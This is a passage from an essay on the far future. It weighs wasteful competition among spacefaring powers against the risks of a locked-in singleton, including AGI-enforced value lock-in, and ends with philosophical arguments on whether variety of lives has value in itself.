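Even a power that kept pace would need to hold the territory it had claimed. Shulman's plan requires a defensive advantage, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. Without one, the Eudaimonians could never safely shift resources from weapons to happy lives, because locusts would go on arming.

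Carlsmith is wary of how confidently people tell him that war in space would favour the defender. One commenter on his talk put the chance of this at about 80 per cent and guessed that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. The commenter reasoned that an attacker has to send forces across enormous distances to fight someone already there. However, the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they could not dodge fast enough. The commenter also treated separately any technology that could destroy whole regions of space without winning anyone territory, since a defensive advantage would not help much against it.

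The remaining uncertainty is whether copies would keep the original's aims. Bostrom agrees with Shulman that machines could reproduce their instructions almost perfectly, but a mind can acquire new aims by learning, even if it was copied without error. Probes that only followed a plan would be less likely to change their aims than settlers who had to outwit intelligent rivals.

### Values that cannot wait

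A power can expand first and pursue its values later only if those values can be postponed. Carlsmith gives several examples of values that restrict how their holders may compete. A power that refuses to lie or steal may lose to one that does both whenever it is useful. The most competitive strategy might also involve exploitation or tyranny, which a good power would reject even as a means. Liberal societies have done well over the past century, but he doubts that a century is long enough to show that no harsher system could beat them. A power that protects frail biological humans also has a weakness that its rivals may lack.

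Being careful about its values can also put a power at a disadvantage. Powers that reflect less may act faster, even if they make mistakes by their own standards. A power that does not care what its successors want does not have to work to keep their values from drifting. Some values may also be easier to persuade people of than others, whatever their merits.

Buhler (2023) argues in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering* that concern for suffering may be especially hard to postpone. He compares two groups that both want to create happy lives, only one of which minds causing suffering on the way. The indifferent group can start expanding at once, while the other must first check that the software it uses for expansion will not suffer, plan how to avoid terrible conflicts with anyone it meets, and guard against the corruption of its values. The concerned group could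 join the indifferent one and urge caution, but this would slow the expansion, and the cautious members would tend to give in or lose their places.

Competition could therefore preserve a love of happiness while removing concern for suffering. Buhler claims this only other things being equal, and he is deeply uncertain how strong the effect would be. In the example above, a ten-year delay would cancel the benefit of starting 10 light-years from a rival, but would hardly matter between civilizations in distant galaxies.

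Good values could also be an advantage in competition, as in Millidge's account of how cooperation helps groups. Carlsmith doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. When an audience member suggested that markets reward people for satisfying others, Carlsmith replied that markets satisfy buyers in proportion to their wealth. If the richest buyers were neither conscious nor kind, a perfectly efficient market would still serve them.

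### What a locust world might still contain

Carlsmith suspects people may underrate a world run by locusts. The locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be extremely intelligent and keep learning. A questioner objected that a mindless blight might spread just as well. Carlsmith replied that, under enough competition, the blight would eventually have to deal with clever opponents.

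Locusts might also be conscious. If consciousness comes with any mind sophisticated enough to model itself and the world, competition could not easily remove it. But consciousness could still disappear in Bostrom's society of hired modules, where intelligence might survive without anything resembling a whole mind. Consciousness alone would not make the world good either, since a universe full of conscious beings who mostly suffered could be worse than an empty one.

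Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure. He also doubts that beauty would follow from efficiency, since a gazelle is both fast and beautiful but missiles are fast without being especially beautiful. Cooperation might continue where it was useful, but that would give the strong little reason to be kind to the weak. These doubts reflect a general worry that when two qualities only tend to go together, intense selection for one will eventually separate them.

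Variety may fare better under competition. Competitors who keep adapting to one another might form a changing ecosystem, whereas a single power that had decided what was best to make might fill the universe with identical copies of it. Carlsmith notes that this objection to uniformity applies to some utilitarian futures as well as to a universe of paperclips. A locust world could therefore be more varied than a singleton locked into kinder aims.

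He compares the possible result to nature today, which some people think is good on balance and others do not. Still, he thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly be terrible, so he concludes that the best futures would have to constrain it, at least where locusts are concerned, though the control this might require frightens him.

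## How much of the universe's resources competition would waste

Competition can destroy value even when every competitor has good aims. Several powers that each want to fill distant galaxies with happy lives might race to get there first, burning much of the matter and energy those lives would need. A singleton could avoid this waste because it would have no outside rivals, though it would have other drawbacks. How much a multipolar future would lose depends on how powers race for unclaimed territory, how much extra matter and energy they use to travel faster, and how hard it is to seize settled territory.

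### Hanson's wildfire

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) makes the classic argument that the loss could be large. He imagines colonists spreading from star to star. Each colony starts from a "seed", a craft with everything needed to build industry from raw material. The colony grows for a while, then spends what it has built up on launching new seeds, many of which break down or hit dust on the way.

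Hanson assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that technology has stopped improving, and that colonists have varied aims and are free to act on them. He also assumes that whoever lands first in an unclaimed system gets it. He thinks property rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds flying at a large fraction of the speed of light.

Suppose each colony on the frontier founds two more on average. Some colonists could then leave earlier or fly farther between stops. They would lose more seeds, but they would still multiply as long as more than one seed per colony survived, and they would pull ahead of everyone else. Their descendants would become the new frontier until an even faster group overtook them. If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the flight, it founds G = N/A new colonies. The frontier speeds up until G falls to 1, because any faster group would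 die out. At that point, an average of one seed per colony survives, however many each colony launches.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. If the comparison holds, the loss might be small, because colonists in a hurry use only what they can use quickly, and a star gives off its energy over billions of years. Hanson suggests that a wave of alien colonists could have passed through our region long ago and left most of the starlight unused. He never estimates what share of all resources the race would destroy, and his model is compatible with a tiny share.

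Others could also use what the first wave left behind. In a 2008 chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson adds that a few colonists might give up the race and stay where they were. Even if rare, they could resettle the abandoned systems around them and revive a dead region. He gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

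In the same chapter, Hanson argues that colonists would expand slowly if a strong central government kept all their aims nearly the same for a million years and those aims favoured slow expansion. But he thinks the chance to impose such control would not last. While the home system is still growing and inventing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces to overrun anyone who leaves without permission. Once growth slows, it can no longer catch those who have a head start. Some cooperation could survive without a government, because groups of neighbouring colonies that avoided sending seeds to the same targets would waste fewer seeds and might do better in the race.

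### How much rivals spend on a prize

Economists use the term dissipation for the spending of a prize's value on the contest to win it. Their standard model is named after the economist Gordon Tullock. In it, each rival's chance of winning, or its share of the prize, equals its share of the total spending. If the prize is worth V, a rival that spends x when everyone together spends X can expect to gain

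V × x/X − x.

Suppose rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If a rival spends x and the total is X, spending one more unit adds V(X − x)/X² to its expected winnings, so it keeps spending until that figure falls to 1. With n equal rivals, X = nx, so each spends V(n − 1)/n². Together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize's value, which is half with two rivals and 90 per cent with ten. Each of the ten nets 1 per cent of the prize on average, whereas an agreement to divide it equally would have given each 10 per cent.

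The model fits contests in which the spending has no other use, nobody gets it back, and extra effort improves a rival's chances smoothly. In a more general version with n rivals, each rival's chances depend on its spending raised to a power r, and the share of the prize lost is r(n − 1)/n, as long as that is no more than 1. If extra effort hardly helps (r = 0.1), two rivals lose 5 per cent of the prize. If the slightest lead wins everything, equal rivals can together spend the whole value of the prize on average.

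Rivals can also spend only what they already own. Suppose two powers own half a galaxy each and compete for a second galaxy of equal value. If each spends a quarter of a galaxy, together they lose half a galaxy, or a quarter of everything at stake. If the prize were a hundred galaxies, the formula would have them spend 50 galaxies' worth, but they own only one between them. Even if they spent all of it, they would lose less than 1 per cent of the total.

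The result changes if the powers compete in stages, with each new prize as large as everything they have fought over so far. If they treat each stage as a separate contest, they lose half of every prize, and after ten stages they have destroyed about half of all the resources. The amount wasted therefore depends largely on whether powers can reach most of the available territory in one jump from a small base or have to fight over it step by step.

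Hanson's colonists go step by step because he assumes no seed can quickly and reliably travel a million light-years in one voyage. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, proposed going directly. As Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, describes their plan, a civilization would use a small fraction of one solar system to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy, and the probes would then settle the stars there. This takes few generations, so selection has little time to favour the hastiest colonists. But Armstrong and Sandberg did not design the plan for speed, so rivals in a race might use more resources.

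### The price of going faster

A moving ship's kinetic energy is γ − 1 times its rest energy, the energy contained in its mass. If v is its speed as a fraction of the speed of light, then

γ = 1/√(1 − v²).

The ship also needs fuel to brake on arrival, which adds to the mass it has to accelerate at launch. Sandberg gives a formula for the fuel an ideal rocket would need. Combined with the launch energy, it implies that at most a fraction 1 − v of all the mass used arrives as payload. The table shows this share and how far a ship would fall behind a beam of light over a billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

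| Speed as a fraction of light speed | Kinetic energy per unit of rest energy | Time behind light | Largest share arriving as payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.29 | 111 million years | 10 per cent |
| 0.99 | 6.1 | 10 million years | 1 per cent |
| 0.999 | 21.4 | 1 million years | 0.1 per cent |
| 0.9999 | 69.7 | 100,000 years | 0.01 per cent |

A power with no rivals would rarely have reason to use 3.5 times as much energy to raise its speed by less than 1 per cent, from 0.99 to 0.999 of light speed. In a race, however, the extra speed would let it arrive about nine million years earlier, and the rival might respond by going faster still. Real engines would also be less efficient than the table assumes. By Sandberg's formula, a fusion rocket slowing down from 87 per cent of light speed would need a mass about 64,000 times that of its payload when it started braking.

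Even so, the first launch could use little mass compared with that of a solar system. Sandberg mentions payloads of 30 grams and 500 tonnes from earlier work. With ideal engines, landing a trillion of the small ones from 99.9 per cent of the speed of light would use less than a billionth of the Moon's mass, and landing a trillion of the large ones would use about 0.7 per cent. Rivals would waste a large share of the universe's resources only if they sent vastly more ships than this or kept burning much of what they captured to go farther.

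Collisions with dust and gas also limit how much energy is worth using to go faster. Sandberg calculates that gas between the stars would heat a cube-shaped probe one metre across to the melting point of iron at about 99.7 per cent of light speed. A thin rod of the same length could reach about 99.995 per cent. Once both sides had reached the limit, neither could gain a lead by adding energy, so they might send more probes or use ones with a high chance of failing.

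One side might also win without much of a race. Sandberg argues that if two groups know each other's plans, the richer one can send equally heavy probes to all the same places at slightly higher speeds. The poorer group would then have no reason to compete, so little would be wasted. Secrecy could increase the waste, because the poorer group might win a few targets by surprise and the richer one would have to guard against that.

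### War and arms races

The race to settle ends when unclaimed territory runs out, but a power has to defend what it holds as long as it has rivals. The philosopher Émile P. Torres argued in Nautilus in 2018 that settling space could make human extinction more likely. Settlers on different worlds would diverge in body, mind and culture until they could no longer understand or trust one another. Each would arm itself for protection, and its neighbours would take this as a threat and arm in turn. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.

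Torres argues that a shared government could not keep order because its forces would take too long to travel between stars. Threats of retaliation would work only if victims could identify their attackers, which would be hard with perhaps billions of species. Fear could then drive even a peaceful power to strike first.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He expects advanced beings to leave behind the aggression that evolution gave us, but selection among rival powers could reward it again. His case against plunder is stronger. Unless an attacker had far better technology, he argues, the defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in scouting, supply and concentrating their forces. They could also destroy their own resources rather than surrender them. Even if settlers had claimed 99 per cent of the galaxy's stars,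 an attacker would find billions of undefended ones elsewhere.

He also considers galaxy-destroying weapons, which Torres had raised. Pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns. The attack would take at least tens of millions of years. But Torres's argument does not depend on such weapons. Nor does it depend on plunder, since a frightened power might want to destroy its neighbour even if it gained no territory.

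Destroying a settlement would probably take far fewer resources than conquering it. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an essay explaining that invaders have to carry their own braking fuel, because they can't count on finding equipment to slow them down when they arrive. With ideal engines, landing one kilogram of invaders that travel at 0.9 of light speed uses ten kilograms of mass. A missile doesn't need to brake, so it uses about 2.3 kilograms for each kilogram that arrives, and that kilogram hits with the energy of about 28 megatons of TNT.

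*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous physics review of an argument by Beren Millidge, describes possible defences against such missiles. People could live in billions of small habitats on random orbits, so that no single hit would destroy much. Lasers could push an incoming missile off course by burning material off its surface. A missile at 0.9 of light speed covers the last light-hour in about 4,000 seconds, but light from that distance takes 3,600 seconds to reach the defenders, so they would have to be tracking the missile already. The review finds mistakes in several of Millidge's steps but allows that his conclusion, that space favours the defender, may still hold.

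A variant of Tullock's contest shows how much a defensive advantage could reduce waste. Suppose one power holds territory worth V and another tries to seize it, and each unit spent on defence counts for as much as k units spent on attack. If the attacker spends a and the defender spends d, the attacker's chance of success is a/(a + kd). When each side responds optimally to the other, both spend the same amount, and their combined spending is 2k/(1 + k)² of the territory's value. That is half if k is 1, about 17 per cent if k is 10, and 2 per cent if k is 100. If the defender can credibly threaten to destroy the territory before losing it, an attacker who wants its resources has no reason to attack. The calculation leaves out attackers who want only to destroy a rival.

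Nobody has a reliable estimate of k. The closest to an overall figure is the earlier guess by a commenter on Carlsmith's talk, who gave an 80 per cent chance that defence is dominant and an expected loss of 20 per cent from locusts. The second figure follows from the first if locusts destroy nothing when defence is dominant and everything when it isn't. If they destroyed only half in the bad case, the expected loss would be 10 per cent. If they destroyed everything in the bad case and a tenth in the good one, it would be 28 per cent.

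Even for space near Earth, military writers disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Kleitz (*In Defense of Space Offense*, 2025) argues that conflict there favours whoever seizes the initiative, which makes striking first more tempting, though he thinks deterrence and arms control could still prevent war. Goodman (*Offensive Dominance in Space*) also thinks attackers have the advantage. An article in The Space Review disputes this, citing the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz's view that defence is the stronger form of warfare. This debate is weak evidence about war between stars, where attackers would have to cross light-years and defenders could spread out across whole solar systems.

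### What a singleton would waste

A singleton would still have to stop new rivals from appearing. If Hanson is right that a mature civilization could not catch colonists who had a head start, the singleton would need to control launches from every settled system for as long as any unclaimed territory lay within reach. Each settlement would need its own permanent means of enforcement, because help from elsewhere could take decades to arrive. At a quarter of light speed, a police ship would take about 80 years to reach the star Gliese 581, about 20 light-years away.

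A defensive advantage would make it harder for a singleton to retake a system that rebelled, because the system would be defending and the government's fleet attacking. If k were 100 and both sides committed equal resources, the fleet would have only about a 1 per cent chance of success. The same advantage that would make a multipolar future less wasteful could thus force a singleton to devote more resources to preventing rebellion. Policing might still use only a small share of each system's resources if machines did the work, but no one has estimated how much it would use. Ćirković objects that suppressing diversity in this way would be repressive, regardless of the resources required.

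A singleton would probably lose much less by delaying than competing civilizations would. A commenter on *To reduce astronomical waste* pointed out that someone alone in the universe could wait and develop faster probes, while someone with rivals would fear that the rivals would take territory first. Sandberg calculates that, on a journey of a billion light-years, a ship that is faster by a billionth of the speed of light can leave about a year later and still arrive at the same time. Rivals might also wait, but the weaker ones would be tempted to launch early in secret.

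Waiting puts some galaxies out of reach because the universe is expanding. Measured in today's distances, the farthest place a ship could reach is about 15 billion light-years away, and this limit shrinks by about one light-year for each year of delay. The reachable volume therefore shrinks by about one part in five billion a year. A singleton that spent a million years deciding what to do would lose about 0.02 per cent of that volume, along with any starlight it didn't use during that time.

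A singleton could waste far more by using its monopoly badly. Carlsmith warns of stagnation and incompetence, the usual faults of guilds and monopolies, which rivals would otherwise punish. Factions inside a singleton might also fight over its budget. If ten equal factions did so without rules, Tullock's formula implies that they would spend 90 per cent of whatever was at stake, just as ten equal independent powers would.

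The largest loss would come from a singleton that permanently refused to expand. Carlsmith lists limits on space colonization among the ways of restraining competition, and a singleton that adopted them to protect its rule could leave billions of galaxies unused. That would waste more than almost any race between rivals. In a multipolar future, if one power did not expand, others could still use the territory.

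## What a locked-in singleton preserves and what it risks

If a locked-in singleton refused to expand, it would forgo much value because nobody could ever reverse the decision. But permanence is also its main attraction. With no outside rivals, it would never have to race for territory or fight another power. It could also stop value erosion, the gradual loss of aims that people value but that don't help them compete.

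The Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes another motive for locking in values. Leaving them open carries some risk that fascists will one day take control, so it might seem reckless not to lock in good values. But a fascist could use the same argument to justify locking in fascist values, citing the risk of liberal democracy.

### How a power could hold its values fixed

Past rulers died, could not determine what their successors would want, and had no institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. Rebellions, inventions, natural disasters and foreign rivals also upset their plans. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove many of these obstacles.

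Forethought restates their method for a world power that wants to enforce a constitution indefinitely. The power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then puts the AGI in charge, or builds all police and military machines to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. It stores copies of the AGI in several places and, as the working versions learn from experience, reloads the original to check that their goals haven't changed. The essay likens this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

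Copying an AGI protects it well against accidents. If each of ten copies has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in a given year, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in that year is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. But if an AGI misreads a clause, its copies will misread it too, so checking them against the original won't reveal the mistake.

A power could also fix people's values. Forethought imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself. A regime that designed its citizens to approve of it would have little need for secret police. People might even edit their own minds, for example to make their faith immune to evidence.

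### What a million years requires

Suppose a locked-in singleton has the same chance p of collapsing in every century. A million years is 10,000 centuries, so its chance of lasting that long is (1 − p)^10,000. For that chance to be even, p has to be 1 − 0.5^(1/10,000), which is about 0.007 per cent, or 1 in 14,000.

| Risk of collapse per century | Time until collapse is as likely as not | Chance of lasting a million years |
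|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 660 years | Effectively none |
| 1 per cent | 6,900 years | Less than 1 in 10⁴³ |
| 0.1 per cent | 69,000 years | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.007 per cent | 1 million years | About a half |

The risk doesn't have to start this low. In what Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government can at first secure its power for only ten years, but uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Seventeen of these terms add up to more than a million years. If the government has a 96 per cent chance of getting through each one, it has about an even chance of getting through them all. But the last term is about 655,000 years long, so by then the risk must have fallen to roughly 0.0006 per cent per century.

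No human institution has lasted long enough to show that such a rate is achievable. Forethought gives reasons to expect the risk to fall: a mature civilization would face no disruptive inventions, would predict disasters better and might have no rivals. These reasons make long survival more plausible, but we can't infer from them whether the risk would be 0.1 per cent or a thousandth of that.

### Fixing the wrong values

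In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. The Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were less willing to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, so Caplan rejects the idea that these systems ended because they were unworkable.

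He thinks the successors lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could protect its future leaders from such comparisons by cutting off outside contact, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world state would not face this dilemma, because its leaders would have no better society to look at and it could stagnate without risking conquest. Stagnation might even make it safer, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid changes that threaten the regime".

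The historical evidence fits this account, but there is little of it. Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. He gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His figure rises to 25 per cent if the number of countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1 per cent if the number doesn't fall. These estimates are consistent only if the chance of ending up with one country is at most 20 per cent, since a quarter of anything higher would exceed 5 per cent. Yet he also writes that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. Perhaps he expects most world governments to leave countries formally independent.

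His estimates also cover a much shorter period than lock-in. A regime with a 6.7 per cent risk of collapse in each century has an even chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to be nearly a thousand times lower.

In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin as a democracy, but if it later became totalitarian, no free countries would remain outside it. Forethought adds that people who seize power over the whole world are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic. A dictator would have no need to listen to opposing arguments.

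Whether locking in values is worth this risk depends on how often an open civilization would have good aims. Suppose that in each century it has a 1 per cent chance of adopting bad aims if its aims are good, and a 4 per cent chance of recovering if they are bad. In the long run, it will have good aims 4/(1 + 4), or 80 per cent, of the time. A locked singleton keeps whatever aims its founders chose. If every century counts equally, locking in has the higher expected value only if the founders are more than 80 per cent likely to be right. But if an open civilization could never recover from bad aims, it would almost certainly end up with them permanently, and locking in would have the higher expected value even if the founders were probably wrong.

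These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but Caplan's history suggests that foreign examples help bad regimes recover. If so, recovery would be slower in any singleton, whether or not its values were locked.

### Misunderstanding the right values

Founders could also choose the right values but misunderstand what those values require. James Madison believed in liberty but owned slaves. If a court had asked him to explain the Constitution he helped write, his answer would have allowed slavery. According to *what is lock in*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses "desired dystopia" for a world that people want because they are misguided, and that falls far short of what they could have achieved.

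Checking each new version of an AGI against the original would preserve such mistakes. By this test, a version that understood justice better than its founders did would look the same as one that had gone wrong. Fixing the wording of an aim would not settle what it means, either. An AGI instructed to protect all persons would have to decide whether some new kind of mind was a person. If it used the founders' understanding, it would repeat their errors, but if it used a better one, the founders would have fixed less than they intended.

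A locked-in singleton could preserve errors that new generations might otherwise correct. Max Planck suggested that science advances mostly because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. Forethought thinks the same may be true of moral progress, which could end once people can choose their descendants' values.

Founders who know they might be mistaken could lock in a method of reflection instead of a list of conclusions. This would help where they had misunderstood something they cared about, because their own values would give them reason to welcome the correction. It would not protect against a tyrannical founder, who would leave the method out.

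### Whether progress needs rivals

Caplan expects a totalitarian world state to stagnate, but a kinder singleton might stagnate too if progress depends on rivalry. The best-known historical evidence comes from Europe. In a VoxEU column, the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that modern economic growth began there partly because no ruler ever united the continent. European rulers competed for talented people, and a thinker silenced in one country could move to another. Smugglers carried Galileo's banned books out of Italy, and his *Discorsi* was published in Leiden in 1638.

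In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel traces this advantage to the fall of the Roman Empire. No later empire replaced it, and according to his publisher, Princeton University Press, he argues that the resulting fragmentation encouraged political, economic, scientific and technological breakthroughs. In passages quoted by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, he says that rivalry between states helped less by driving innovation than by stopping conservative forces from suppressing it everywhere at once. He credits David Hume with making this point in 1742. In China, by contrast, the imperial court could end Admiral Zheng He's ocean voyages.

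Mokyr himself notes that India, the Middle East and Africa were also fragmented for much of their history but didn't see the same growth. He answers that Europe was politically divided but culturally united. Scholars shared Latin and a network of correspondence, so they could write for the whole continent. The size of their audience mattered, just as the size of the market mattered to Matthew Boulton, who told James Watt that it wasn't worth making his steam engine "for three counties only". By this reasoning, a singleton would have one advantage over a divided world, because its inventors could reach everyone.

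Fragmentation also did serious harm. Mokyr lists war, protectionism and coordination failures, and Stanford News (2019) describes the 1,500 years up to the Second World War as full of conflicts.

Historians disagree about how much of Europe's growth came from its fragmentation, and nobody can test this by rerunning history with a united Europe. *Culture and institutions*, a review of Mokyr's work, argues that he gives too much weight to a few extraordinary people and too little to institutions, rivalry between states and outside shocks.

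Seventeenth-century censorship is also a distant analogy for a singleton that might last a million years. A civilization that had already invented everything useful would lose nothing if invention stopped, but its art and moral understanding could still stagnate. Scheidel's point about suppression applies to both. This concerns what a lack of change would prevent, not whether it would also be bad in itself.

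### Competition inside a singleton

A singleton could set up competition among its own provinces. Caplan names two benefits of competition between governments. Governments have to treat people well enough to keep them from leaving, and it is easier to see which policies work best when different ones exist side by side. Self-governing provinces could provide much of both benefits without armies. Heller's *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle* quotes Scheidel, who also credits the stability of Europe's state system with preserving the gains from whatever worked, and a singleton could be more stable than that system ever was.

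A singleton would make it harder to give dissenters refuge. Printers in Leiden could publish Galileo because the authorities in Italy had no power over them. Inside a singleton, a province could publish a banned book only as long as the central government allowed it. An AGI that enforced a right to publish, even against that government, might protect authors more reliably than Europe's borders did. But it would protect only the kinds of dissent the founders had thought to include, whereas Leiden's independence protected books nobody had anticipated.

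Competition between provinces inside a singleton may also leave its aims untested. If the central government decides what counts as success, the provinces will find better ways to achieve its aims, but their results may not show whether those aims are wrong. The provinces could help correct the aims only if the government had committed to learning from them. If the government let successful provinces grow at the expense of others, it might also bring back the competitive selection it was meant to prevent.

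### Fixed peace, procedures and ends

How serious these risks are depends on what the singleton fixes. It could fix only peace, forbidding its members to attack one another but otherwise leaving them free. It could fix procedures, such as the rules for making and amending laws, while leaving its aims open to change. Or it could fix its ends, the purposes for which it uses its resources, which would make it a locked-in singleton in the full sense.

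| What it fixes | Wrong values | Misunderstood values | Stagnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | Low risk, unless the peacekeepers seize power | Mostly limited to what counts as an attack | Low risk, since members can differ |
| Procedures | Depends on who takes part and whether a faction can gain control | People can correct mistakes if critics get a hearing | Depends on how well the rules protect dissent |
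| Ends | Permanent if the founders chose badly | Permanent, unless the ends include being open to correction | High risk wherever the ends leave no room for novelty |

A permanent peace would prevent war, but it wouldn't stop Bostrom's fitness-maximizers from outgrowing everyone else. That would take taxes or limits on copying, which go well beyond keeping the peace. A permanent peace would also protect whatever distribution of property existed when it began. Forethought points out that if star systems went to whoever reached them first, the groups that were strongest at the start of space settlement could keep nearly everything.

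Locking in a singleton's procedures can end up locking in its goals too, even if no one changes a rule. If today's majority can design the next generation of voters, it can make sure they never want an amendment.

A procedure may be too weak to correct a serious wrong, even when voters remain free to change their minds. Forethought suggests that the American founders may have made some of their liberal values last for an extremely long time by writing them into the Constitution. The Constitution also had an amendment procedure, but slavery survived under it for more than 70 years and was abolished by amendment only after a civil war. In a singleton that had locked in peace as well as procedures, opponents of slavery would have had to rely on the amendment procedure alone.

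## Is a variety of values good in itself?

A locked singleton could keep the peace, waste little and even choose good aims, yet still hold a whole civilization to one set of values for billions of years. This uniformity might hide mistakes or slow invention, and it might also be a loss in itself. If so, that is a reason to favour futures with many value systems, provided that selection does not remove the variety.

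### Four reasons for wanting variety

People defend variety for at least four reasons, which are easy to confuse. John Stuart Mill gave the best-known one in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that people are fallible and so should try different "experiments of living" and learn from the results. He credited Europe's progress to its many different paths, much as Mokyr and Scheidel do. In this argument, variety is a means of discovery, and a civilization that already knew how to live well would no longer need it. Mill also thought individuality was part of a person's well-being, but that is a reason to value each individual life, not the differences between lives.

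Many people also simply like variety. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Population ethics and the value of variety* argues that anyone who finds the thought of one happy hour repeated for eternity awful needs no deeper justification for wanting a different future, even if the people living in the repetitive one would approve of it. But a preference is a reason mainly for those who have it. If a singleton designed citizens who loved repetition, people today could still oppose that future, but nobody in it would lack anything they wanted.

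Others hold that each way of life is good, so something valuable is lost when any of them disappears. The eighteenth-century philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder thought that every culture had its own standard of happiness and that it was a mistake to judge one culture by another's standard. Isaiah Berlin argued that there are many ultimate values, that some of them conflict, and that no common scale can settle every conflict. A society devoted to honour and one devoted to mercy may each achieve something the other can't. In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), G. A. Cohen argued for keeping the valuable things we already have rather than destroying them merely to replace them with slightly better ones.

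The remaining claim is that variety itself makes a whole better, and only this claim gives variety final value. It differs from Cohen's view. Suppose a culture vanishes and a new one takes its place, equally good and equally unlike all the others. Cohen would regret the loss, but someone who cared only about variety would not, because there is as much of it as before. Now suppose a civilization can fill an empty galaxy with either a copy of a culture it already has or a new one that is no better. Cohen's principle doesn't help with this choice, since it protects only what already exists, while the claim about variety favours the new culture. This difference is important because most of what a long future will contain doesn't exist yet.

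### Wholes worth more than their parts

Variety might make a whole more valuable without improving any of its parts. Chisholm (1986), in *Brentano and Intrinsic Value*, draws on the philosopher Franz Brentano, who thought it better to combine unlike goods than like ones. Chisholm compares two identical beautiful paintings with a beautiful piece of music. Contemplating either painting is slightly better than contemplating the music, but one painting and the music together seem better than both paintings. If a painting is worth 10 and the music 9, the two paintings add up to 20 and the mixed pair to 19, so variety must add more than 1 for the mixed pair to be better.

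In 1903, G. E. Moore stated the general principle that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Philosophers call such wholes organic unities. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) gives the example of an ugly patch of colour that makes a painting more beautiful. Moore's own example was consciousness of a beautiful object. He thought that the object has little value if nobody sees it, and so does bare consciousness, but that the two together are worth far more than the sum of their separate values.

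*Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (Hurka 1998) distinguishes two readings of Moore's principle that the value of a whole can differ from the total value its parts would have on their own. On Moore's own reading, the parts keep their value and the whole has some further value. A universe of identical happy people would then lack that further value, but each person's happiness would still count in full. On the reading Christine Korsgaard has defended, the parts can change in value when they join the whole. Each person's happiness could then count for less because others have the same kind, which is harder to accept.

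Moore's principle allows variety to add value but doesn't prove that it does. Heathwood notes that critics attribute the value of variety to its effects, such as preventing boredom. The second painting may seem less valuable only because we imagine enjoying it less. To test fairly whether variety is good in itself, we have to suppose that repetition leaves every experience as good as before.

### Copies that count for less and less

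Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher Will MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney, applies this idea to whole populations. It compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two lives are similar. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but almost all prominent theories of population ethics, the field that compares possible populations, imply that Homogeneity is better.

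The argument for Homogeneity starts by raising everyone in Variety to the well-being of the best-off person, while leaving their lives as different as before. This benefits some people and harms nobody, so it seems to be an improvement. The new world has the same levels of well-being as Homogeneity, and if only those levels matter, the two worlds are equally good. Homogeneity must therefore be better than Variety. Anyone who gives variety final value has to deny that only levels of well-being matter.

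The draft offers several reasons to think variety is good in itself. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any of its replicas, and reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. It would also seem a terrible loss if some wonderful kind of experience never happened because a very slightly better kind filled the universe instead. And most people would prefer a long life of many different joys to one that repeated their best moment forever, even if they could never get bored.

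That last comparison is less convincing for a whole population, because a person can enjoy and remember the variety in their own life, but nobody experiences the variety of a universe. In his reply to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill argues that utilitarians treat the boundaries between persons as morally unimportant, so what holds within a life should also hold across lives. This won't persuade people who think those boundaries matter. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and benefits no one. MacAskill replies that people who value art or the natural environment for its own sake have to accept similar trade-offs.

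On the saturation view, kinds of experience form a landscape in which similar kinds lie close together. Each good experience adds welfare at its own place and at nearby ones. As welfare builds up at a place, the value there rises more and more slowly and never passes a ceiling.

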